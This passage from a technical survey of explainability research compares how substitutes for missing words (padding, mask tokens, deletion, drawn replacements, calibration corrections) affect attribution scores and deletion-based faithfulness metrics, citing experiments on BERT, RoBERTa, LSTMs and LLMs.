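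W is a table of weights and b is a list of offsets. A question with four answer options has 16 weights and 4 offsets. MCal learns them from pairs of complete and altered texts, adjusting them so that the corrected output for the altered text matches the model's answer for the complete text as closely as possible. Every local optimum of this training problem is also a global one, so training can reliably find the best correction of this form for the available data. Because the bias grows with the share of missing words, the researchers recommend a separate correction for each replacement rate.

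The tests of MCal covered images, tables and text. The text experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open left-to-right model, with two sets of multiple-choice medical questions. The string "UNKWORDS" replaced between 0% and 90% of the words. The table shows the average missingness bias.

| Treatment | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| "UNKWORDS", no correction | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| Deletion | 0.150 | 0.259 |
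| Hiding from attention | 0.027 | 0.140 |
| Retraining on altered text | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| MCal | 0.0009 | 0.009 |

Suppose the model normally chooses each of the four letters equally often, but now chooses one of them more often and the others less. A bias of 0.161 corresponds to choosing that letter 51% of the time, and a bias of 0.0009 to choosing it 27%.

The deletion row is the paper's "replacement-based" method for text. The comparison therefore leaves out replacement words drawn from a corpus or a second model, so it can't show whether MCal outperforms them. Deletion was hardly better than a strange placeholder on one dataset and worse on the other. Hiding words from attention helped a great deal on MedQA but only moderately on MedMCQA.

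MCal's very low figures are less impressive than they look because MCal is fitted almost directly to the quantity that the test measures. At the optimum, its offsets make the average corrected probability of each answer equal to the share of complete training texts for which the model chose that answer. Retraining beat MCal on brain scans, and Sridhar and colleagues report that a single MCal correction for all replacement rates usually does worse than retraining.

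Accuracy is more independent evidence, and with MCal it was at least comparable to the uncorrected model's at every replacement rate. The researchers tested the explanations themselves by using LIME and SHAP on brain scans, where MCal improved scores on a standard metric. For text, they offer only a case study with GPT-4o-mini. In a question about a cancer drug's side effects, the correction raised the importance of "hematuria" (blood in the urine) and lowered that of "suprapubic" (the location of the pain). This doesn't show that the model relied on "hematuria", though a doctor might find the corrected explanation more sensible.

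### What a correction can and cannot repair

Suppose an attribution method explains the log-odds of a two-label classifier and corrects them with the same affine function for every text. Each value v(S) then becomes a·v(S) + c. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value use only differences between values, so c cancels and every score is multiplied by a. If a is positive, the ranking of the words and the signs of their scores stay the same.

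Separate corrections for different rates of alteration can fix more than a single correction can. If "UNKWORDS" lowers the log-odds by 2 whenever it appears, every leave-one-out score is 2 too high. Adding 2 back to the log-odds of the altered texts alone fixes the sizes and signs of the scores but doesn't change the ranking of the words.

MCal's published settings would often lack a matching correction even for this case. They round the share of missing words to the nearest 10% and use the correction for that level. One missing word in a 100-word question is 1%, which rounds to zero, so the program would apply the correction for complete texts. A developer who wants leave-one-out scores should fit a correction on texts with a single missing word.

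Decker and colleagues propose a more cautious correction, ReCalX, which divides all the logits by a single number, the temperature. They fit a different temperature for each range of replacement rates. Dividing by the temperature makes an overconfident model less confident without changing which label scores highest. With two labels, it can lower an output of 0.9 on filler-only text to the desired 0.6, but it can't raise 0.3 to 0.6. Missingness bias depends only on which labels score highest, so a temperature doesn't reduce it. On a breast-cancer dataset, Sridhar and colleagues measured a bias of 0.102 both with and without a temperature. Decker and colleagues tested ReCalX on images and tables, not on text.

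Both corrections need the probabilities or logits of all possible answers, which some providers withhold. MCal also suits a short list of answers better than open-ended text, because W would have ten billion entries for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Sridhar and colleagues suggest keeping only one weight per answer in such cases.

### Whether it is still the same model

A retrained or corrected model is not quite the model the user wanted to explain. Hase and colleagues accept this but argue that developers should prefer the retrained model, because its explanations depend more on what it learned from the data. Madsen and colleagues also want developers to deploy the maskable model, so that the model being tested is the one people use. They contrast this with earlier methods, which remove the important words, retrain a copy of the model, and test the copy.

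This answer works for a developer who has yet to release a model, but it doesn't help an auditor who must explain a decision that a model has already made.

Similar accuracy doesn't show that the retrained model can substitute for the original. On SST-2, models with accuracies of 92.89% and 92.43% could disagree on up to 14.7% of the reviews. It is better to measure how often the two models give the same output on the same complete texts, though models that agree may still rely on different words. Training on altered text can spread a model's reliance over more words than the original model used. For example, if "superb" is often missing during training, the model may learn to use "wonderful" as well.

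The objection is weaker when only the outputs are corrected. Decker and colleagues point out that their correction preserves the model's predictions and the information in its outputs. MCal can change predictions, but it leaves the underlying model frozen, and accuracy on complete texts stayed about the same. However, the attribution scores explain the corrected output, so anyone who reports them should also report the correction and how often it changes the answer on complete texts.

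A developer who can neither retrain nor correct the model can still choose the substitute that does best on the checks. The developer can also use leave-one-out rather than Shapley values to avoid removing many words at once, since Jain and colleagues and Sridhar and colleagues both found that the bias depends on how much of the input is missing.

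## Testing the choice where the right answer is known

Checking how a model responds to altered text shows whether a substitute disturbs the model, but not whether the resulting attribution scores are right. On ordinary text, nobody knows the right scores. People can mark the words they consider important, but a model may rely on other words. Sarpong and Commey note that on ERASER, a benchmark with such markings, methods that do well on automatic metrics often fail to find the marked words. The methods may be wrong, or they may be correctly identifying other words that the model used.

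Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by building a task around a rule they choose. They train a model until it follows the rule, then check which substitutes for missing input let an attribution method recover the rule.

### Scores for pairs of words

Jumelet and Zuidema made the most direct comparison of padding with random replacement words. They trained small networks on artificial languages in which certain symbols have to match, such as an opening and a closing bracket. They scored pairs of symbols because scores for single symbols can't show which ones a network matched with each other.

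Group ablation is the pairwise version of leave-one-out. It removes both words and measures the change in output, v(N) − v(N \ {i, j}). The Shapley interaction index compares the joint effect of two words with the sum of their separate effects:

$$\text{SII}_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\big]$$

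The part in square brackets is zero if the effects of the two words add up. The Shapley–Taylor index averages the same differences with different weights. Integrated Hessians applies Integrated Gradients a second time, to the scores from the first, which gives one word's contribution to another word's contribution.

For example, each absent bracket in the string "()()" can be replaced with its counterpart of the other type, so that "(" becomes "[". The network outputs 1 for a well-formed string and 0 otherwise. With the second pair in place, the output is 1 if both brackets of the first pair are present, 0 if only one is ("(]" or "[)"), and 1 if neither is ("[]"). The difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. Averaging this difference over all sets S gives an index of 4/3 for matching brackets and 1/3 for all other pairs, so the index recovers the rule.

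To measure how well a method recovers the rule, Jumelet and Zuidema use the average relative rank. For each word i, they rank its scores with the other words from 0 for the lowest to n − 1 for the highest, and look up the rank R_i(j) of its correct partner j. If I is the set of correct pairs, then

$$\text{ARR} = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{(i,j) \in I} \frac{R_i(j)}{n-1}$$

In a string of 11 symbols, a correct partner with rank 8 contributes 0.8. A perfect method gets 1 and random scores get about 0.5. The measure depends only on the order of the scores, so a substitute can do well even if it produces scores of the wrong size.

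### Artificial languages

The networks reached 100% accuracy on both the training and the test strings, which is only possible if they learned the grammar. The published results are for a single-layer LSTM with 20 units, and Jumelet and Zuidema report similar results for transformers.

In the simplest language, the first two symbols must be identical and the rest are random, so only the first two matter. For example, "aabcb" is correct and "cabcb" is not. The table gives the average relative rank when the replacement is the zero vector and when it is a whole string drawn from the well-formed or the corrupted examples.

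| Method | Zero vector | Well-formed strings | Corrupted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

With the zero vector, no method found the pair every time, even though the rule was simple. With drawn strings, all four methods did, though two of them needed the strings to be well-formed. The best corpus depends on the summary rule. A fifth method, Archipelago, which measures the output when only the pair is present, scored 1.00 with corrupted strings and only 0.24 with well-formed ones.

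The second language consists of nested brackets of two types, in strings of up to 20 symbols. Jumelet and Zuidema corrupted strings by changing a single bracket. They tested more substitutes here, including the bracket-type swap from the example above.

| Method | Zero vector | Single draws | Joint draws | Conditional draws | Bracket swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 0.822 | 0.938 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
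| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 0.876 | 0.923 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.583 | 0.881 | 0.952 | 0.991 | 0.999 |

The zero vector did worst in every row, probably because the network was never trained on inputs with gaps. Drawing each missing bracket separately by its overall frequency did much better, and using its frequency at that position instead hardly helped (0.885 on the Shapley interaction index). Drawing all the missing brackets from one real string did better still, because those brackets at least fit each other.

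The bracket swap works because it changes every symbol and keeps the structure. But someone has to know the rule to design it, and Jumelet and Zuidema say it is unclear what the equivalent would be for English. Such a replacement is also not always best. In a third language, made of palindromes, a similar replacement scored 0.933 on the Shapley interaction index, while joint and conditional draws both scored 1.000. The zero vector scored 0.472, slightly below chance.

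Conditional draws also needed no second model here, an advantage they lose on real text. The languages are so small that the researchers could generate every string up to a certain length and pick those that shared symbols with what remained of the input. Some draws must have been corrupted or have fitted the remaining symbols only in part. If every completed string were well-formed, the network would accept all of them, v(S) would always be 1, and every pair would score zero. In English, BERT's preference for grammatical replacements can likewise hide what a grammar classifier relies on.

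Differences of several hundredths in these results deserve little weight, because sampling could account for them. Whole baseline strings and joint draws should give the same average scores. They agree closely on the Shapley interaction index for brackets (0.921 and 0.923) but differ by 0.076 on the Shapley–Taylor index.

**The group-ablation results don't fit the published formula.** Swapping both brackets of a matching pair leaves a well-formed string, so the output doesn't change and the formula scores the pair 0. Swapping brackets from two different pairs breaks the string and scores 1. Matching pairs should therefore rank last with the bracket swap, but the reported rank is a perfect 1.000. The program probably reversed the sign. The Shapley indices don't have this problem, so they are safer to rely on.

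### From brackets to English

Jumelet and Zuidema then applied the same methods to their RoBERTa classifier of acceptable and unacceptable English sentences, with replacement words from the Google Books corpus. This is their only experiment that includes the padding token. For the correct pairs, they used a parser that links each word to its parent, the word it depends on grammatically. In "I mixed the sugar into the butter", the parent of "sugar" is "mixed" and the parent of the first "the" is "sugar".

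| Method | Zero vector | Padding | Single draws | Joint draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.702 | 0.757 | 0.518 | 0.491 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.746 | 0.668 | 0.714 | 0.696 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.577 | 0.516 | not tested | not tested |

The ranking from the bracket language is largely reversed. The zero vector moves from last place to first on both Shapley indices, and joint draws now do worse than single draws. But neither padding nor random words is consistently better in the table. Padding is the best substitute for group ablation, the worst for the Shapley interaction index, and nearly tied with single draws on the Shapley–Taylor index.

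The difference between the models may explain the reversal. Jumelet and Zuidema suggest that the zero vector is a better neutral value among RoBERTa's embeddings than among those of their small networks. Unlike the LSTM, RoBERTa was also trained on texts with masked words, so its training included positions that carry no information about the word.

The replacement words were also much cruder than in the artificial languages. A random draw from the four brackets restores the original about a quarter of the time, but a random English word almost never fits. The output is therefore probably low whichever two words the program replaces. Group ablation then can't distinguish a word's parent from any other word, which would explain why its ranks with randomly drawn words (0.518 and 0.491) are close to chance.

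The English experiment doesn't include conditional draws, the best general substitute for brackets. Jumelet and Zuidema leave them to future work and suggest drawing them from a masked language model. The experiment therefore shows that words drawn without regard to context did no better than fixed fillers here, but not whether drawn words in general do worse on English.

The most serious difference is that a parse tree isn't a known answer, because RoBERTa may judge sentences without relating each word to its parent. In "She hurt himself", the error lies between "she" and "himself", but both depend on "hurt", so a method that correctly linked the two would lose points. A word's parent is also often its neighbour, so a substitute that makes neighbouring words interact, regardless of grammar, could score above 0.5. Jumelet and Zuidema warn against making strong claims about faithfulness from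 this experiment. They call the difficulty of applying results from small tasks to large models the "attribution generalisation problem" and consider it unsolved.

### Planted shortcuts

A known rule can also be added to real text. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted artificial cue words in three collections: short film reviews (SST2), film reviews about ten times as long (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They used three kinds of shortcut:

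- Single token: the symbol "#0" or "#1" determines the label.
- Token in context: "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if another special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both symbols are present and whichever comes first determines the label.

They copied random texts, inserted the symbols, set the label to match and added the copies to the training data, which made it 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also put one of the symbols into some ordinary texts without changing the label, because the model might otherwise have treated any text with a strange symbol as a special case.

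Two tests confirmed that the models used the shortcuts. On new texts whose label depended only on the shortcut, these models were right at least 99.7% of the time. Models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, so no other words in those texts indicated the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

The attribution method then has to rank the shortcut tokens above the others. Precision is the share of shortcut tokens among the one or two top-ranked tokens, depending on the shortcut's length. A random ranking gets about 0.1 or less. The table shows the precision of Integrated Gradients on BERT with three baselines, when the scores explain the logit.

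| Data | Shortcut | Zero vector | Mask token | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | single token | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| SST2 | token in context | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| SST2 | ordered pair | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| IMDB | single token | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| IMDB | token in context | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| IMDB | ordered pair | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Toxicity | single token | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
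| Toxicity | token in context | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Toxicity | ordered pair | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.18 |

The mask token averaged 0.65, the zero vector 0.44 and padding 0.36. Padding beat the mask token only once, on the simplest shortcut in the shortest texts. These results agree with Enguehard's for padding and the mask token, and are stronger evidence because the correct answer doesn't depend on another filler.

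However, the mask token's advantage depends on whether the scores are computed for the logit or the probability. With the probability and 1,000 steps, the mask token's average fell to 0.46, and it did worse than the zero vector in five of the nine cases. The average for padding fell to 0.27.

The zero vector's results on BERT look suspicious because they are the same for logits and probabilities, and they match the precision of a simpler method that multiplies each embedding by its gradient without following a path. Bastings and colleagues conclude that extra steps from a zero baseline make no difference. BERT's rescaling of its input vectors may explain why. If the path shrinks a token's whole input vector towards zero, the rescaling undoes the shrinking, so the first layer receives practically the same vector until the very end. Integrated Gradients would then hardly measure the effect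 of a missing word, and its low precision would be weak evidence against zero as a substitute.

The choice mattered less on an LSTM, where the averages were 0.88 for the zero vector, 0.84 for the unknown token and 0.82 for padding. The ranking of baselines on one architecture therefore doesn't carry over to another, even with the same data and shortcuts.

Bastings and colleagues also varied the substitute in LIME. With 3,000 altered copies per text on BERT, precision averaged 0.83 with the unknown token, 0.78 with the mask token and 0.76 with deletion. They suggest the unknown token scored highest because it occurs in fine-tuning and the mask token doesn't. All three averages are higher than the best average for Integrated Gradients, so the choice of method mattered more here than the choice of substitute.

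The most accurate method on BERT scores each token by the length of its gradient, without using a substitute for missing input. Its precision was 0.87 to 1.00. But the scores have no sign, so they can't show whether a word raised or lowered the output. On the LSTM, when a shortcut had two tokens, the same method usually found only one of them.

The substitutes did not include randomly drawn words. The main weakness of conditional draws is that predictable words get low scores. Planted symbols would be an unusually easy case for them, because a second model trained on ordinary text would hardly ever predict "#0". A fairer test would plant a shortcut inside a familiar phrase. The published figures come from a single training run for each model, so small differences between substitutes may be due to chance.

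### Later tests on other models

Researchers designed most of the later tests to compare attribution methods, not substitutes, so they offer only indirect evidence on the choice of filler.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews as more realistic shortcuts. One actor appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones. GPT-2 learned to rely on the names even when they occurred in 0.3% of the training data. In that setting, its accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the researchers inserted the name of the actor associated with negative reviews.

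Eshuijs and colleagues then checked whether each attribution method gave the planted name higher scores than a random name in the same review. Integrated Gradients separated the two names less well than LIME and their own method, which traces the output of individual attention components back to the words. But they don't state which baseline they used for Integrated Gradients. Bastings and colleagues showed that this choice alone can change the method's precision from 0.28 to 0.99, so the poor result may be due to the baseline as much as the method.

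The rule can come from examples in the prompt instead of the training data. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) tested six models from the Llama-2, Gemma-2 and Mistral families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. In one task, the prompt shows that "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", so the rule could be to add two letters or to double the number. A single example, in which "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two, so a good attribution method should give that example one of the two highest scores.

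Leave-one-out, with the example hidden from attention in every layer, generally worked best. Ye and colleagues call this somewhat obvious, because the task can't be solved without the decisive example. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline often did worse than the size of the gradient alone. Comparing leave-one-out with Integrated Gradients doesn't isolate the effect of the substitute for missing input, because the two methods also summarise the outputs differently, and because leave-one-out was used to explain the model's preference for the correct answer over the rival one, while Integrated Gradients was used to explain only the correct answer. The experiment does show that hiding text from attention can recover a known rule in generative models of this size.

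The known answer can also be something missing from the text. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used pairs of sentences that differ only in an inserted or deleted expression of sentiment. They scored features rather than words, using a second network to extract the features from GPT-2 Small's internal vectors. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the attribution methods scored 0.792 at identifying insertions but only 0.520 at identifying deletions. Word scores may also miss deletions, since they divide credit among the words present, but this experiment didn't test that.

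Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, instead removed the rule. They trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on meaningless 20-token texts, such as shuffled punctuation marks, with random labels. Since there was no rule to learn, no word or position should receive the highest attribution score more often than any other.

All six attribution methods nevertheless had preferences. Kamp and colleagues measured how far the distribution of top-ranked positions was from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1. On texts of unique punctuation marks, Integrated Gradients had a distance of 0.23 with BERT and 0.04 with ModernBERT. Its preferences among the marks themselves were stronger with ModernBERT (0.18) than with BERT (0.07), so a newer model doesn't guarantee less biased scores.

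They used the default settings of a software toolkit, so the results don't show how much the substitutes contributed to these preferences. The same design could show this if a developer trained a classifier on random labels and scored the same texts once with padding and once with drawn words. The classifier, the texts and the summary rule would be identical, so any preference that appeared with only one substitute would come from that substitute, provided there were enough draws to rule out sampling noise.

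## Scoring explanations without favouring one substitute

Tests with a known rule require a model trained for the purpose. To judge explanations of an existing model on ordinary text, researchers mostly use deletion metrics, which remove the top-ranked words and measure how far the output falls. But these metrics also have to replace the removed words with something, so an explanation made with the same substitute has an advantage unrelated to its quality.

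### What the metrics measure

Let R be the top-ranked words of a text, for example the top 20%. The two most common deletion metrics are

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R) = v(N) - v(N \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency}(R) = v(N) - v(R)$$

Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better, as in the tests of fixed fillers. Both formulas include the value of an incomplete text, so they depend on a removal rule, just as attribution scores do.

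Researchers don't agree on how to remove words. The ERASER benchmark, which made both metrics standard for text, deletes them. *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (2026) replaces them with padding, and *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) uses a mask token. Their scores therefore aren't comparable, even though the metrics have the same names.

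Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can also contradict each other. Suppose a model gives 0.95 to a review that contains "superb", "wonderful" and "film". An explanation that ranks "superb" first has the better sufficiency (0.01 against 0.35), because the output is 0.94 with "superb" alone and 0.60 with "film" alone. One that ranks "film" first has the better comprehensiveness (0.05 against 0), because the output falls to 0.90 without "film" but stays at 0.95 without "superb". Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who picks a metric has to justify it by what the explanation is for.

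### The advantage of a matching substitute

If R contains a single word, R's comprehensiveness is that word's leave-one-out score, calculated with the metric's substitute. A leave-one-out explanation that uses the same substitute therefore always gives the top rank to the word with the highest comprehensiveness, even if the substitute has a strange effect on the model. In the review "It's also, clearly, great fun", replacing a comma with padding lowered the output by 0.089. A metric that uses padding would record the same fall and count the comma as a correctly identified important word.

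For longer lists of words, the advantage is likely but not certain, because the words interact. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that this advantage exists for linear models. If the metric replaces an input x_i that has weight w_i with zero, the output changes by w_i x_i, so methods that score inputs by this product, such as Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, get the best possible result. If the metric adds random noise to the input instead, the change depends on w_i but not on x_i, and methods that use only the gradient do best.

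The same paper compared more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, and their ranking changed depending on what the metric substituted for missing parts of the image. Rankings were more stable with insertion, a metric that starts from an image made entirely of filler and restores the top-ranked parts first. But 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, so a stable ranking can still be unreliable.

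Pham and colleagues demonstrated the problem on text with BERT classifiers. They compared four versions of leave-one-out: input marginalization (an average over likely replacements from BERT), padding, the unknown token and plain deletion. They call the padding version "zero", as Kim and colleagues did, because padding is entry zero in BERT's vocabulary, so the "zero" results concern the padding token, not the zero vector.

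The researchers removed words in order of their scores, one at a time, until 20% of the text was gone. They measured the area under the curve of the predicted probability, where lower is better. One version of the metric deleted the words, and the other replaced each with the word BERT predicted as most likely. The table shows the results for film reviews (SST-2) and sentence pairs (e-SNLI).

| Explanation made with | SST-2, scored by deletion | SST-2, scored with BERT | e-SNLI, scored by deletion | e-SNLI, scored with BERT |
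|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input marginalization | 0.4732 | 0.4922 | 0.3912 | 0.2816 |
| Padding | 0.4374 | 0.4970 | 0.2798 | 0.3240 |
| Unknown token | 0.4464 | 0.5047 | 0.3742 | 0.3636 |
| Deletion | 0.4241 | 0.5065 | 0.2506 | 0.3328 |

On SST-2, plain deletion ranks best when the metric deletes words and worst when the metric replaces them using BERT. Input marginalization does the opposite on both SST-2 and e-SNLI, ranking last with the deletion metric and first with the BERT metric. The same reversal occurred when RoBERTa supplied the replacement words. Kim and colleagues had reported that input marginalization was better, but they used only the BERT version of the metric and didn't test plain deletion.

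Explanations made with padding or the unknown token also score better than input marginalization when the metric deletes words, although neither was made by deletion. A metric can therefore favour explanations whose substitute is similar, but not identical, to its own.

Input marginalization beats padding on SST-2 by only 0.005 with the BERT metric. Pham and colleagues got 0.4824 instead of 0.4922 when they used Kim and colleagues' longer list of candidate replacements. That difference would triple the lead. A technical detail of a substitute can therefore affect the score more than the choice between two substitutes.

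### Removing words and retraining

To avoid this bias, Pham and colleagues also used remove-and-retrain (ROAR), a test from image research. The tester scores the words in every training and test text, removes the top-ranked 10% from each text, trains a new classifier on what remains and measures its accuracy. Texts with missing words are familiar to the new classifier because it was trained on them. Low accuracy indicates a good attribution method, since it means the removed words carried information that the rest of the text couldn't replace.

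The original SST-2 classifiers had an accuracy of 92.62%. The table shows the average accuracy of five retrained classifiers after the researchers deleted the top-ranked words.

| Explanation made with | 10% removed | 20% removed | 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 74.59% | 68.94% | 67.89% |
| Input marginalization | 76.22% | 70.07% | 66.54% |
| Random ranking | 89.22% | 87.75% | 85.62% |

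Both explanations are far better than a random ranking. The difference between them is statistically significant only for the top 10% of words, where deletion does better (p = 0.037). When BERT replaced the top-ranked words, none of the three differences was significant (76.79% against 77.36% for the top 10%). Even if the explanations were equally good, six independent comparisons would have about a one in four chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer input marginalization and only weak evidence for deletion.

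Retraining tests how much information the removed words carried about the label, which isn't quite the same as how much the original model relied on them. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, illustrate the difference with the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." If the original model relied only on "great", a correct explanation ranks "great" first. But when "great" is removed, the retrained model can use "liked" and remain accurate, which makes the explanation look wrong. High accuracy after retraining can therefore mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the data are redundant.

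Their solution is to mask 10% of the words, retrain, compute new scores with the retrained model, mask the next 10%, and so on. Once "great" is gone, the new model has to rely on "liked", and a good attribution method gives that word a high score in the next round. On an artificial problem with four redundant features, this recursive version recovered the correct order of removal, while ordinary ROAR didn't. But the later scores explain the retrained models, so the result evaluates the attribution method in general and not one explanation of the original model.

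Madsen and colleagues applied the recursive test to eight datasets and two kinds of model and found that no attribution method was consistently best. They used a mask token to keep the length of each text constant, because length can help predict the label. Retraining puts the substitute in the model's training data, but researchers still have to choose which substitute to use.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) point out in *F-Fidelity* that the removed words can also leak the label, because the pattern of removals may depend on the class and the retrained model can learn this pattern. Suppose the explanation removes praise from positive reviews and complaints from negative ones. A retrained model may then learn that a review with leftover praise is negative, and it would remain accurate because the explanation had found the right words.

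### Human highlights and randomised weights

Pham and colleagues compared the top-ranked words with words that people had highlighted. They measured the overlap as the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either set.

| Data | Input marginalization | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.238 | 0.276 |
| e-SNLI, at least two annotators | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| e-SNLI, three annotators | 0.281 | 0.341 |
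| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.044 | 0.089 |

Deletion agreed better with people on all the data. On SST, the words that input marginalization picked were more often right (51% against 48%). Its agreement with people was still lower because it found fewer of the highlighted words (52% against 61%), which fits the low scores it gives predictable words.

This test doesn't use a substitute, so neither explanation can benefit from a match. But agreement with people doesn't show that the classifier relied on the words they highlight. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) used e-SNLI to test whether top-ranked words that overlapped more with human highlights also better preserved the model's prediction. In three models, the correlations were all between −0.04 and 0.04. With about 400 texts per model, the study could have missed a correlation below about 0.14, but not a strong one.

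**Randomising the classifier's weights** tests whether explanations depend much on the classifier. Pham and colleagues replaced the final layer's weights with random numbers and recomputed the scores. On SST-2, the scores of 71% of words changed sign with deletion, compared with 62% with input marginalization. On e-SNLI, the figures were 56% and 50%. The sizes of the scores also changed less with input marginalization. One reason is that words BERT can predict score near zero whatever the classifier's weights are.

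An explanation that stays the same when the classifier's weights are randomised can't be a good account of what the classifier learned. But a large change doesn't show that an explanation is right, since scores drawn at random would change too. No one knows how many signs ought to change, either. The check can identify a bad method, but it can't determine which of two methods that respond to the weights is better.

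### One missing word or half the text

None of these tests found a clear benefit from filling a single gap with BERT's suggestions. Pham and colleagues attribute this to how little damage a single deletion does. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the original classifiers lose on altered texts.

| Altered text | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word deleted | 3.52 | 4.92 | 1.10 |
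| One word replaced by BERT | 2.20 | 4.86 | 0.24 |
| About half the words deleted, as in LIME | 16.38 | 25.74 | 17.85 |

An SST sentence has about 20 tokens, so when one is replaced, the other 19 usually make the label clear. The text is also still close to a normal sentence, so a more natural replacement would improve it little. By contrast, LIME's altered texts have lost much of the evidence and are often ungrammatical fragments.

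These figures don't separate the two causes. Some of the 16.38 points are a correct response to lost information, and no substitute could or should restore them. A small loss of accuracy also doesn't guarantee accurate attribution scores, because accuracy changes only when the predicted label does. Replacing the comma with padding, for example, didn't change the label but gave the comma a misleading score.

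Pham and colleagues then tested whether BERT's suggestions help when many words are missing. They made two versions of LIME explanations for SST-2 reviews, each using 1,000 altered copies per text. One version deleted the missing words, and the other replaced each with BERT's most likely word. To compare the versions, they removed the top-ranked words from the reviews and retrained the classifier. They removed the words in three ways: deletion, replacement by BERT, and replacement by a copy of BERT trained further on film reviews. The retrained classifier was less accurate with the BERT version in all nine comparisons, by 0.1 to 6.6 points.

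A match between the substitutes used by the test and the explanation method can't explain this result. Ordinary LIME did worse even when the test deleted words, as ordinary LIME itself does (accuracy was 75.51% against 73.99% with 10% of words removed). The largest difference deserves less weight because leakage may have inflated it. With ordinary LIME, accuracy rose from 75.30% to 77.45% when the share of deleted words increased from 20% to 30%, although losing more words shouldn't make the label easier to predict.

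BERT made practically no difference to LIME's agreement with human highlights. The overlap was 0.319 without BERT, 0.317 with it, and 0.313 with BERT trained further on film reviews. This is compatible with the retraining result because the two tests measure different things. An explanation scores well on the retraining test if it finds any words that help a classifier predict the label, including names or function words that happen to be more common in one class. People highlighted phrases that express a strong opinion. More natural text could therefore help LIME find predictive words without bringing it closer to human judgement.

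### Changing only the metric's substitute

Basu and Chakraborty tested how much the metric's choice of substitute matters when the explanation itself doesn't use one. They scored tokens with attention weights and gradients from seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, kept the top 20% of tokens in each text, and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They measured how much of the original prediction remained and compared the result with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of random selections that the explanation beats, so 50% is no better than chance.

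| Model and data, attention weights | Deletion | Tokens from other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.2, IMDB | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |

For Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, the same explanations score very well with one substitute and worse than chance with the other. Gradients scored about 84% with both, so the substitute also determines which method scores best. The difference is reversed on IMDB's long reviews, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long text changes it more drastically. In 5 of 28 combinations of model and data, changing the substitute moved the attention weights' score across 55%, the paper's threshold for positive evidence.

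Comparing explanations with random selections is useful because it shows how much of the fall in output any removal would cause. With deletion, 18 of 56 explanations did worse than chance, which raw scores alone would not have shown. But even with this comparison, an explanation has an advantage when it is scored with the same substitute used to make it. If padding in place of a comma acts like a negative word, an explanation made with padding finds the comma, while a random selection usually misses it.

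Padding did very badly as the metric's substitute when the model was GPT-2. On 100 SST-2 reviews, the attention weights had a win rate of 13.4% with padding and 59.8% with deletion. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the low rate with padding to degenerate outputs. Their formula also counts a tie as a loss, so if the model gave the same output to any text full of padding, every explanation would have a win rate near zero. The low rate is therefore evidence against using padding in the metric rather than against the explanations.

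Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, correct a different bias. Some recent metrics keep each word with a probability equal to its score and replace the embeddings of the others with zeros. If one method gives three words 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and another gives them 0.45, 0.4 and 0.35, the ranking is the same, but the first method keeps 80% of the words on average and the second only 40%. The first will usually look better on sufficiency because the model receives more of the text. Huang and Chan raise every score to a power α, chosen separately for each explanation so that

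$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

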